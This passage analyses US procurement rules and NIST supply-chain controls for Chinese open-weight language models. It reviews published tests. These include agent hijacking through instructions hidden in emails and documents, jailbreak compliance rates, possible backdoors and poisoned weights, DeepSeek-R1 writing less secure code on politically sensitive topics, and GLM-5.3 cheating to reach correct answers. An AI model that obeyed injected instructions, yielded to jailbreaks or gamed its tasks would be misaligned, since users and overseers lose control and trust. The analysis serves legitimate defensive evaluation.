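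The draft would have treated Mistral the same as DeepSeek, and one foreign component could have disqualified an American product. The notice warned contractors that the ban covered open-source model components from abroad. The draft's definition also did not make clear how to classify ordinary cases, such as a model that engineers in California and London trained in a Norwegian data center.

Contractors objected to this breadth. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of government contractors, called the restriction "overly broad" in its April comments. It pointed out that even companies with American headquarters use cloud services around the world, foreign training data, developers overseas and open-source components from international communities. Applied literally, the restriction could therefore have excluded most of the American products it was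 meant to favor.

In June, GSA published a heavily revised draft that narrowed the clause to large language models, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explained. The dispute continued in August, when ACT (2026), a technology trade group, asked GSA to replace "absolute" language on foreign components with a risk-based standard and to exempt developers who publish models but do not host them. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia worried that the clause might exclude open-source AI, as Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). Nvidia's Bruce Andrews summarized their position: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

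GSA moved partway toward that position in the final text. It issued the clause as a class deviation effective October 19, 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow. The clause applies when the government buys a language model or a product in which one is a material feature. It generally does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). An agency that downloads weights for free is not buying anything, so the clause should not cover the download either.

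Some terms on foreign AI remain. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), refers to parts of the clause that impose requirements on "origin, ownership, jurisdiction, or foreign control". GSA softened how far contractors must pass those terms on to others, and it did so by distinguishing three kinds of openness:

- A **fully open model** is one whose design, weights, code and datasets are all public. Contractors do not have to pass the foreign-control terms down to it.
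- An **open-LLM component** is open-source software that forms part of a language-model system. It gets the same relief.
- An **open-weight model** has public weights, but its training code and data are not public. It gets no such relief.

The accounts by Will and Wiley include no explanation from GSA for this choice. A plausible reason is that outsiders can inspect a fully open model's training data for planted material, wherever the developer is based. But few models would benefit, because developers rarely publish their training data. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi get no relief, and most American open-weight models wouldn't either.

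It is also unclear what an American vendor would have to do differently for an open-weight model. The final clause defines a subcontractor as a supplier that handles government data. Moonshot handles none when a vendor downloads Kimi and runs it on the vendor's own servers, so Moonshot would not be a subcontractor and the vendor would not have to pass the terms on to it. The vendor would still have to comply with the clause. The relief for open models therefore doesn't settle whether the vendor may sell a product built on Kimi or on Mistral's weights, which depends on the foreign-control terms. A vendor should get the contracting officer's interpretation of those terms in writing before making an offer.

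Vendors must also use "best efforts" when vetting AI subcontractors and keep records of those efforts. They must tell the government within seven days if a material change makes the model materially more biased, less safe or less accurate. This gives agencies notice of some changes inside approved products, whatever the model's origin.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Who must follow it | What triggers it | Downloaded weights | Other firms' derivatives | Who can make exceptions |
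|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532, DeepSeek ban | Defense Department, and contractors on its work | DeepSeek, High-Flyer or a company tied to it developed the AI | Covered | Probably covered if they contain DeepSeek's weights | Defense secretary |
| Section 1532, other companies | The same, if the secretary issues guidance | The developer is on a list, domiciled in a covered nation or under its influence | Covered if the guidance includes them | Unclear | Defense secretary |
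| Section 6604 | Intelligence agencies and their contractors, on national security systems | DeepSeek's application, or a successor application or service | Doubtful | Doubtful | Standards from the Director of National Intelligence must include exceptions |
| Rules on Chinese military companies | Pentagon contracting officers | A contract with a listed company, and from 2027 indirect purchases | Probably not, if free | Unclear from 2027 | The Pentagon, under its waiver procedures |
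| No Adversarial AI Act (bill) | Executive agencies | The AI is on the council's list | Covered if listed | Not addressed | Agency head, after notice to the budget office and Congress |
| GSA clause | Vendors selling language models under contracts that include it | Origin or foreign control of the AI | Only inside something the government buys | Depends on the foreign-control terms | Contracting officers decide whether to add it to existing contracts |

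So far, federal restrictions on Chinese open-weight models apply mostly to one company, DeepSeek. Under the rules in the table, a Defense Department office can run Kimi or Qwen from downloaded weights, unless the secretary has restricted them without publishing the decision. Civilian agencies are in a similar position because Homeland Security's order names only DeepSeek.

### The case for rules by origin, and the costs

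The best argument for a rule based on origin is that ordinary officials can apply it. A contracting officer can find out in a few minutes where a company has its headquarters but cannot test a model with a trillion weights for a backdoor, and most agencies have nobody who could. Congress can also act faster by naming a company than officials can by building a case. The government issued its first public FASCSA order almost seven years after the law passed, while section 1532 gave the Pentagon 30 days to act.

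A rule based on domicile is also hard for a developer to escape. A company whose app is banned can release another, and a ban on DeepSeek does not cover a new laboratory in Shanghai. A rule covering AI from companies domiciled in China would apply to that laboratory from its first day, whatever it called itself or its models.

A rule based on origin is easy to apply to a hosted service, because the operator is usually known. It is much harder to apply once someone else has adapted a model's weights and renamed the result, because tracing the origin can take extensive investigation. Extending the rule to these derivatives would cover them formally, but it would sacrifice some of the simplicity that justified the rule.

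Lists of companies are also open to challenge in court, as in Alibaba's case. The biotechnology company WuXi AppTec won a preliminary injunction in August 2026 that blocked its listing as a Chinese military company. The same month, an appeals court told a lower court to reconsider its ruling against the drone maker DJI, according to Baptista and Chen. These cases are about whether the government had enough evidence of military ties. A rule based only on domicile would avoid most of this litigation, since few companies can dispute where they are based, but it would also cover Chinese companies with no military ties.

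For the most capable models, the restrictions set agencies back only about three months of progress, by Raschka's measure. The loss could be larger for an office that needs a small model for a particular task if the best one is built on Qwen. Exceptions are meant to handle such cases, but under section 1532 the defense secretary must decide each one. Few office managers will seek an exception for a tool that sorts shipping records, so in practice the rule is close to a ban for minor uses.

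Vendors' uncertainty about their own products is the more serious problem. The Coalition's complaint is persuasive against a rule that covers every foreign component, because no company could trace all its training data and open-source code to a country. It is weaker against a rule that covers only model weights, because a vendor knows, or can find out, which model files its product loads and can reasonably be expected to ask its supplier where they came from. Congress could remove much of the uncertainty by banning products that contain a listed developer's weights, altered or not, but allowing those that only learned from its outputs. Some distilled models would escape the ban, but officials would have trouble identifying those anyway.

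ACT's proposal to judge components by risk would allow a harmless French model and could still exclude a dangerous American one. It suits hosted services well because an agency can find out who runs the servers and where the data goes. For weights, it works only as well as the available tests for hidden behavior. Supporters of origin rules can reply that an agency without a reliable test needs some other basis for caution, but this argument holds only if a model's origin is evidence about what is in its weights.

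The government has also used a test based on who controls an AI system. In June 2026, after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, President Trump told national security agencies to adapt "commercial or open-source" AI in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system their missions depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement applies regardless of where the developer is based.

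An agency's own copy of a model does well on most of this test, even if the model is Chinese, because the developer cannot withdraw or update it. An American hosted service does worse unless the contract limits what the provider can change. But if the agency's copy contained a backdoor, anyone who knew the trigger and could get it into the model's input might be able to degrade the system from outside, even on a server the agency fully controls.

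## What do the SR-3 and SR-5 controls require of an agency that downloads a model?

When no order or statute bars a model, an agency decides for itself whether to run it. The official who authorizes the system relies on an assessment of its security controls, two of which deal with how the agency obtains its technology. SR-3 covers supply-chain controls and processes, and SR-5 covers acquisition strategies, tools and methods. Both come from NIST's catalogue of controls, Special Publication 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*.

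NIST wrote SR-3 and SR-5 mainly for organizations that buy from suppliers. Much of SR-3 still makes sense for a free download, but the parts of both controls that rely on a contract do not. Neither control requires an agency to show that a model has no backdoor.

Agencies rate each system low, moderate or high according to how much harm a security failure would do. Each rating has a baseline, a starting set of controls that the agency can adjust. SR-3 and SR-5 are in all three baselines, according to the pages *SR-3* and *SR-5* on CSF Tools, a reference site for security staff. An agency that runs a model on even a low-impact system therefore has to address both. NIST's latest release of the catalogue, in August 2025, left both controls unchanged.

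### What the controls say

Under SR-3, an agency has three duties, and NIST leaves blanks in each for the agency to fill in:

- It must establish a process to find and fix weaknesses in the supply chain of a system or component. The agency decides which system or component, and which of its supply-chain staff take part.
- It must use controls that protect against supply-chain risks and limit the harm if something goes wrong. The agency decides which controls.
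- It must document its choices in its security and privacy plans, its supply-chain plan or another document that it names.

SR-5 requires an agency to use "acquisition strategies, contract tools, and procurement methods", again of its own choosing, to protect against, identify and reduce supply-chain risks. In its discussion of the control, NIST suggests that an agency could hide what a purchase is for, require tamper-evident packaging, write contract terms against tainted components, or restrict purchases from "untrustworthy suppliers". NIST doesn't specify which suppliers are untrustworthy.

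Because of the blanks, each agency decides whether a model's country of origin matters under SR-3 and SR-5. One agency could fill in SR-3 with a rule that staff use only models from American developers. Another could allow any developer but require staff to check each file against the developer's published hash (a short code computed from the file's contents) and run the model on an isolated machine. Both could comply with SR-3, because an assessor would check whether each agency had followed its own rule.

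NIST also publishes enhancements, which are additions that an agency can attach to a control.

| Enhancement | What the agency must do | How it applies to a free download |
|---|---|---|
| SR-3(1), diverse supply base | Use several sources for the components it names | Works. The agency can keep another developer's model ready |
| SR-3(2), limitation of harm | Make it harder for adversaries to identify and target its supply chain | Partly works. A contingency plan helps, but a list of approved vendors has no vendor to include |
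| SR-3(3), flow-down to subcontractors | Ensure that subcontracts contain the same controls as the main contract | There is no contract to pass down |
| SR-5(1), adequate supply | Ensure that it won't run short of critical components | Works easily. The agency can store a spare copy of the weights |
| SR-5(2), assessment | Assess the component before selecting, accepting, modifying or updating it | Applies in full |

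None of these enhancements is in NIST's three general baselines. CSF Tools lists SR-5(1) only in the moderate and high baselines for industrial control systems. SR-5(2) is therefore optional, although it is the only one of the five that requires an agency to examine the component itself. NIST says this assessment should look for backdoors, among other things, and suggests methods ranging from code analysis to penetration testing. An agency that adopts only the baseline versions of SR-3 and SR-5 has not committed to any such assessment of a model, though other controls in the catalogue require general vulnerability scanning.

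### Where foreign ownership comes in

Neither SR-3 nor SR-5 names a country or mentions foreign ownership. NIST raises foreign ownership under SR-6, a control in the moderate and high baselines. SR-6 requires an agency to review the risks from its suppliers and their products as often as it thinks necessary. NIST's discussion of the control includes "foreign ownership, control or influence" in that review, along with the supplier's risk management and its ability to vet the companies that supply it. Reviewers may use intelligence reports as well as public information.

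*DoD Commercial-Off-the-Shelf (COTS) Information and Communications Technology Supply Chain Risk Management*, a June 2025 Department of Defense memo, defines foreign ownership, control or influence. It exists when a foreign interest has the power, "whether or not exercised", to direct a company's affairs in a way that could expose information or harm programs that support national security. On an isolated network, an assessor would mostly worry about harm to the program.

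NIST's longer guide to supply-chain risk is Special Publication 800-161, *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (2022). It identifies the underlying problem as organizations' limited visibility into how others develop and deploy the technology they acquire. The guide advises federal agencies to assess suppliers against a consistent set of factors, including foreign ownership, control or influence and how the agency will use the product. A Chinese developer would therefore count against a model but would not by itself rule it out. Foreign control is likewise only one factor when the Federal Acquisition Security Council considers an exclusion order.

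### The missing seller

When an agency buys software, a contracting officer checks for exclusion orders, adds the required clauses and can make the vendor answer questions before the agency accepts the product. None of this has to happen when an engineer downloads weights from a model hub. The engineer accepts a license, but an open license usually offers the weights "as is" and doesn't require the developer to answer a questionnaire, permit an audit or report a problem it discovers later.

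Much of the official guidance assumes that there is a vendor. The Pentagon's memo requires that "the vendor" document and maintain the provenance of components. It applies to commercial off-the-shelf products, a category that does not fit a free file from a hub well. The National Security Agency and its foreign partners likewise advise organizations to assess vendors' security practices and obtain audit rights in contracts, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*. That advice suits a hosted service, but an agency that downloads weights has no vendor to audit. It can still follow the partners' advice to keep an inventory of its AI components.

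NIST anticipated downloads in one place, the purchasing control SA-4, where it suggests that a component's documentation could record the "date of purchase or download" and the download source. But under SA-4, an agency puts requirements into an acquisition contract, and the developer is supposed to provide the documentation. An agency that downloads weights would have to write the record itself.

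SR-3 still works fairly well when there is no seller, because its three duties fall on the agency. Staff can identify weak points in a model's supply chain, restrict what the model can do and write down their decisions without help from the developer. The duty to limit harm is particularly useful because it doesn't depend on knowing whether the weights are poisoned. An agency can deny the model permission to run commands, have people review important outputs and keep another model in reserve.

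SR-5 is harder to apply to downloads than SR-3, because blind purchases, packaging and contract terms are irrelevant to a free file. However, an agency can still write an acquisition strategy for downloads that specifies who approves them, which hub accounts staff may use and which checks a file must pass before it reaches a working system. The simplest approach would be to treat a download as a purchase and send it to the same people for approval. Otherwise, the security office may not know there is a model to assess, as happened when Pentagon staff put DeepSeek on their workstations in 2024.

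An agency could also gain a seller by paying an American company to supply and support the same weights. The company could promise to deliver the right file, fix the software around it and give notice of changes. But unless the developer had shared its training data, the company would know no more than the agency about what the model learned. The purchase would make SR-5 much easier to satisfy but would barely reduce the risk of a backdoor from the original training.

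### A Chinese model on an isolated defense network

Suppose a defense program wants to search maintenance reports with Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's open-weight model, on a classified network with no internet connection. The network is a national security system because it is classified, but the Pentagon applies the controls for such systems to all its systems, according to the *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025). The guide's AI-specific measures are optional, but every AI system still needs an assessment and an authorization.

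The Pentagon's June 2025 memo lists minimum controls for commercial products, including SR-3, SR-4 and SR-6. SR-4 covers provenance and is in none of NIST's general baselines. The list omits SR-5, but NIST's baselines include it. The control set for national security systems builds on those baselines, so a program covered by that set probably has to meet SR-5 anyway.

Before looking at any of these controls, the assessor should find out whether the law has already decided the matter:

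- **Section 1532.** The ban would end the matter for a DeepSeek model unless the defense secretary granted a waiver. For Kimi, the program should ask whether the secretary has issued any unpublished guidance against other Chinese developers.
- **Exclusion orders.** The program should search SAM.gov for orders that apply to defense agencies. Homeland Security's DeepSeek order covers neither Kimi nor the Pentagon.
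- **Section 3252.** The Pentagon's memo tells components to check an internal list of products restricted under this law before using them in national security systems.

A match on any of these stops the process regardless of test results, unless a waiver or exception applies. If the program finds no match for Kimi, the assessor can then assess the model itself. The table also shows how the answers would change if the program bought an American vendor's fine-tune of Kimi.

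| What the assessor would ask | Kimi, downloaded for free | American vendor's fine-tune of Kimi |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the model, and which plan covers it? (SR-3) | The program's supply-chain plan | The same plan, plus the vendor's duties under the contract |
| Is this the file that the developer released? (SR-4) | A hash that matches one from Moonshot | The vendor's digital signature, and its record of which Kimi files it started from |
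| What went into the training? (SR-4) | Moonshot's public documents | The vendor's own training data, but only Moonshot's public documents for everything before that |
| Who controls the supplier? (SR-6) | Company records and intelligence on Moonshot | Records on the vendor, and on Moonshot if the assessor asks about the vendor's sources |
| What did testing find? (SR-5(2), if the program adopts it) | The program's tests and any published ones | The same, plus the vendor's tests and a comparison with the original Kimi |
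| What limits the harm if the model misbehaves? (SR-3) | Isolation, narrow permissions, human review and a substitute model | The same |
| Who decides when the model changes? (SR-3 and SR-5) | The program, which can retest before installing a new file | The vendor proposes updates, and the contract should let the program test and refuse them |

The fine-tune would produce more evidence, because an American company has signed a contract, answered the questions and accepted duties that Moonshot never would. An assessor who looked only at the vendor would also find no foreign ownership. Yet most of what the model learned came from Moonshot's training, and the vendor's involvement adds another opportunity for somebody to tamper with it. Fine-tuning might weaken a backdoor, but the program can't assume that it has.

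For that reason, an assessor should give the two versions much the same scrutiny for hidden behavior. The vendor's contract is evidence of how the vendor handled the files and who will fix them, but it is weak evidence about Moonshot's training data, because the vendor is only repeating public information.

If the evidence has gaps, the program can still ask for authorization. Under the Pentagon's AI guide, the program records departures from the standard controls in its security plan, tracks unresolved risks and leaves the decision to the authorizing official. The official might reasonably let Kimi search maintenance reports that a mechanic will read, but not let it order parts or change records on its own.

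### How a poisoned model can pass and a clean one can fail

If an attacker planted a trigger phrase in Kimi's training data without Moonshot noticing, every copy from Moonshot would carry the same poisoned weights. The defense program could download the official files, confirm the hashes, scan for malicious code, isolate the server and document every step. The assessor should then find that the program satisfies SR-3 and SR-5, because it filled in the blanks in both controls and did exactly what it wrote. But the matching hashes would show only that the program has an exact copy of the poisoned model.

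Adopting SR-5(2) would make the program more likely to find a backdoor, but NIST doesn't require the assessment to find every one. If the tests missed the trigger, the program would still have a poisoned model despite its record of competent testing.

Suppose the model is clean, but an engineer copied it from a colleague's drive and installed it without telling anyone. Nobody recorded where the file came from, named a responsible official or chose any safeguards. The program fails SR-3 and SR-5 even though its weights are identical to those Moonshot published. It deserves to fail because it got a clean model by luck and had no way of knowing the model was clean.

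The controls test how an agency behaves, so they provide indirect evidence about what it acquired. This is also true of ordinary software, but the evidence there is stronger because a skilled reviewer with the source code can often see what a program does. A reviewer cannot read a model's weights in the same way. *SAFE-AI* (2025), the research nonprofit MITRE's guide to applying NIST's catalogue to AI, warns that most organizations will acquire large language models, both open-source and proprietary, with "little or no method of determining the risks" of running them.

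An agency that satisfies SR-3 and SR-5 well is still less likely to install a file that someone has swapped or added malicious code to, and more likely to know which machines to disconnect if researchers later find a backdoor. But an authorizing official would be wrong to conclude from compliance with the two controls that the model is safe.

### NIST's unfinished guidance for AI

Since 2025, NIST has been working on more specific guidance in the form of overlays, which adjust the general controls to a particular kind of system. An overlay can include suggested text for the blanks that agencies fill in, which would help with SR-3 and SR-5 because they consist largely of blanks.

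The work is running late. After releasing a concept paper in August 2025, NIST aimed to publish its first draft for public comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began that October. In January 2026 it had only an annotated outline for discussion. In that outline, NIST (2026) moved the target for the first draft to the third quarter of the fiscal year, which ended in June, and planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. In early December 2026, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), still listed only the concept paper and the outline. (The title dates from October, when NIST renamed the project to comply with an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".)

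The January outline covers predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts when a machine will break down. Language models will get their own overlay later, but the outline gives some idea of NIST's approach. The vulnerability scanning control leaves the timing blank, and NIST proposes scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model and at intervals based on risk. It also suggests including model files in the official record of a system's configuration, so that a change of weights would show up as a change to the system.

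For supply chains, NIST proposes adding the controls on provenance and component authenticity. Its incomplete list of additions omits SR-3 and SR-5, probably because NIST assumes that agencies already meet the moderate baseline, which contains both. If NIST takes the same approach in the language-model overlay, agencies may get little help filling in the blanks in SR-3 and SR-5, where they need it most.

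The outline does not solve the missing-seller problem either. For several controls on developers, NIST assumes that the AI comes from inside the system's own boundary, from a separate group in the same organization or from a third-party vendor's product. A model that an agency downloads from a stranger does not clearly fit any of these. In any case, NIST says that the overlays will be voluntary suggestions and that organizations can use as many or as few as they like.

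### Section 1513 and the Pentagon's AI security framework

The Pentagon faces a more binding requirement. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the same defense act that banned DeepSeek, requires the defense secretary to develop a security framework for AI that the department acquires. The framework must cover data poisoning, tampering and other supply chain risks, and its definition of AI technology expressly includes model weights and training data. It should draw on NIST's publications as far as possible. The secretary must then add the resulting requirements to the Pentagon's purchasing rules or take similar action.

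The requirements would apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under an agreement with the Pentagon. They would cover the American vendor in the Kimi example but not Moonshot, which has no such agreement. If the program downloaded Kimi and ran it with its own staff, no company would have to meet the requirements. The framework might still apply, but only if a free download counts as a system the Pentagon has "acquired", a term Congress did not define. A contractor that hosted Kimi for the program would have to meet the requirements, but it could answer only for its own handling of the weights.

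The secretary had to send Congress a progress report by mid-June 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a framework or a purchasing rule under section 1513. Congress wanted the framework to extend existing programs such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how defense contractors protect government information, but CMMC now provides less to build on than Congress expected. In January, Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) told contractors to expect the new requirements through CMMC and the purchasing rules. Wakeman's *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (2026) reported that in July the Pentagon suspended CMMC's next phase and began a 60-day review, keeping contractors' self-assessments but dropping the planned requirement for outside certification. Officials were still working out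 how to change the program in late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

CMMC would be an awkward template for checking weights even if it were running smoothly, because it was designed to stop outsiders from stealing information from a contractor's computers. It could help protect an American developer's weights from theft or tampering, but a contractor with excellent computer security can still deliver a model that somebody else poisoned before the contractor downloaded it.

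Section 1512 of the same act fits a model that nobody sold better, because it requires a security policy for all AI "used within" the department, whether or not a contractor supplied it. The policy must address data poisoning, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under such a policy, the Pentagon could require programs to test downloaded weights before using them, which the baseline versions of SR-3 and SR-5 do not require.

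## What have tests of Chinese open-weight models found?

Published tests of several Chinese open-weight models found that some obeyed malicious instructions more readily than American models, repeated Chinese government positions, or wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned Tibet. None of the tests described below confirmed that anyone had planted a backdoor, but the testers were mostly looking for other things.

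A bad result can have at least four causes:

- **A deliberate backdoor.** Someone trained the model to misbehave when a trigger appears.
- **Political shaping.** The developer trained the model to give the answers that Chinese rules require.
- **A side effect of training.** The model picked up the behavior by accident while the developer was working toward something else.
- **Weak safety training.** The developer did too little to teach the model to refuse harmful requests or to ignore malicious instructions.

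The cause matters because it affects what else could be wrong with the model. An agency can measure weak safety training and guard against it, but someone who planted a backdoor would have tried to hide it from the agency's tests.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI must also assess security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' AI. That mandate is broad enough to include backdoors.

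In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The DeepSeek models were R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1. The American models were Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the open-weight gpt-oss. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). The results therefore apply to a copy of the model on an agency's server, whereas the flaws in DeepSeek's app do not.

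CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a user's email or documents and the agent working through them follows it. Agents running R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running the leading American models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away users' login details. NIST's summary gives only the ratio, so the underlying rates could be 1% and 12%, or 5% and 60%.

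CAISI also tested jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Both results suggest weak safety training rather than a planted backdoor. A backdoor would normally respond to a trigger that only its maker knows, but anyone can write a hijacking instruction or copy a jailbreak from the internet. DeepSeek also has little obvious reason to let strangers take over its customers' agents.

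Hijacking is the more serious problem for a federal agency. Few employees will ask a model to help with a crime, but an agent that sorts public comments or job applications constantly reads text from outsiders. Isolating the server would stop a hijacked agent from sending passwords to an attacker, but the agent could still delete or alter files inside the network.

When NIST released the results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested models from one Chinese company. Its results did not cover French models, and later tests showed that they did not hold for all Chinese models either.

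### Later tests of GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the best evidence that weak security is not a fixed trait of Chinese models. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published test scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

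CAISI then tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks, hiding them in emails, calendar events and documents. None hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system that kept revising its attack to suit the model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, so it is weak evidence for ranking models.

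GLM-5.2 was inconsistent in refusing harmful requests. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even with a jailbreak. But when CAISI ran it as an agent on 10 tasks that involved building software exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw), it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models.

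These comparisons favor the American models in one respect, because CAISI tested those models with the filters and other protections that their developers add to their hosted services, but tested the Chinese models as bare weights. That is a fair comparison for an agency choosing between an American hosted service and a Chinese download. It doesn't show whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully than American developers do, because that would require testing bare American weights too. An agency that runs a downloaded model could also add its own filters.

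CAISI's other reports leave large gaps:

| Model and date of report | Agent hijacking | Harmful requests | Chinese government narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528, September 2025 | 12 times more likely than American models | 94% with a jailbreak, against 8% | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as American ones |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | No result | No result | About 26% in Chinese, 7% in English |
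| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | No result | No result | No result |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | No success with public attacks | Mixed | No result |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | No result | Did not refuse hacking tasks | No result |

The V4 report covered only capability and cost. CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models but cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Because CAISI has an official role in promoting American AI, publishing results that favor Chinese models makes its unfavorable ones more credible. CAISI later compared GLM-5.2 with V4 and other models, and judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most resistant to hijacking of the open-weight ones.

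CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) first published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on July 23, 2026. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights by July 27. The institutes ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. None of these results covers the newer K3.1 Pro, and an agency can't assume that it has the same strengths or faults.

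Two other groups tested Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and they too compared a protected service with a model that has few protections. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 cheated to reach correct answers and violated instructions. Such cheating is probably a side effect of training, because rewarding correct answers can accidentally reward shortcuts too.

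Much of this work measures how useful a model would be to a hacker rather than whether it is safe for the agency running it. The House Homeland Security Committee reported that an attacker who breached several South Korean banks in the fall of 2026 used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Removing DeepSeek from the banks' own computers would not have prevented the breaches. A model skilled at hacking is dangerous to its operator mainly when it works as an agent and someone hijacks it, or when it exceeds its instructions.

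### Less secure code on political topics

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure programs when its instructions mentioned topics the Chinese government considers sensitive. Of all the behaviors described in published findings, this one looks most like a backdoor.

The researchers ran the full R1 weights directly, so no filter on DeepSeek's service could have affected the results. They used 50 programming tasks and varied the model's standing instructions by adding a few words that had no bearing on the task, describing whom the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran every task five times with each of 121 variations, which produced 30,250 responses per model. A separate AI model scored the security of each program from 1 to 5.

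R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when nothing was added to the instructions. The rate rose to 27.2% when the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, though the figures work out to 43%. R1 wrote 250 programs for each version of the instructions, so 68 of the programs for the Tibetan system were vulnerable, about 20 more than expected at the 19% rate. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

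CrowdStrike then asked for a complete website for a Uyghur group, using several sensitive terms at once. R1 built a working site but left out any check on who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. Repeated attempts always had severe flaws. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* reported that the flaws disappeared when the researchers asked for the same site in a neutral setting, and called this a "smoking gun". But CrowdStrike itself reported that its neutral version, a site for a football fan club, also had flaws, though far less severe ones. The headline also misreports an increase in the share of vulnerable programs as an increase in the number of bugs.

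There are some weaknesses in the main experiment:

- With 120 variations to compare against the baseline, a few would probably look unusual by chance. CrowdStrike calls several differences statistically significant but does not describe the test it used or any correction for the number of comparisons. Chance is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, though, because the effects were strongest on the topics one would expect.
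- The AI judge identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of the 85 programs that a person checked. Random errors would not create a false pattern. But the judge might have scored code more harshly if it contained political words, and CrowdStrike does not say whether it hid them.
- CrowdStrike tested two Western open-weight models but did not publish how much their code changed with the same words. Readers therefore can't tell how unusual R1's response is.

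The nearest thing to a replication is CrowdStrike's own test of a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. It showed much the same biases, often in a more extreme form. The same company ran that test with the same method, so it is not independent confirmation. But it suggests that a model built on American weights can acquire the problem from DeepSeek's outputs. This bears on the unclear cases in Homeland Security's order, where a derivative contains none of DeepSeek's weights. In 2026 Cisco's researchers likewise warned that country labels can hide inherited behavior, according to Townsend (2026), in *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?*

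CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It favors an explanation called "emergent misalignment", in which training a model toward a narrow behavior changes how it behaves elsewhere. Political training may have taught R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, which then made the model behave badly in general when prompts contained them. CrowdStrike did not have DeepSeek's training data and offers this only as a possibility.

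The effect seems best explained as an accidental result of political shaping. Its small size doesn't show that it was accidental, because an attacker might prefer a small effect that people overlook. But R1 also openly refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, and someone who had planted a secret weakness in code about banned groups probably wouldn't have drawn attention to those groups by making the model refuse to help them.

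An agency has to deal with the insecure code whatever the cause. It should also be concerned that 19% of programs were vulnerable even when the prompt contained no political words. Carefully reviewing the code before use would address both problems, and CrowdStrike recommends testing a coding assistant in the setting where it will be used.

### Censorship in downloaded weights

The Falun Gong refusals also show that some of DeepSeek's censorship is in the weights, because no outside filter was running. CrowdStrike could read R1's reasoning, the text that the model generates before its answer. In some cases, the reasoning described Falun Gong as "a sensitive group" and raised the possibility that helping might be "against policies". It then set out a detailed plan for the program, sometimes with pieces of code, but the answer said that R1 could not assist.

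Chinese political requirements are the most likely cause. China's rules on generative AI services require them to "adhere to core socialist values" and prohibit content that could incite subversion or undermine national unity. A company that offers its model to the Chinese public must train or filter it to comply, and training changes the weights that everyone else downloads.

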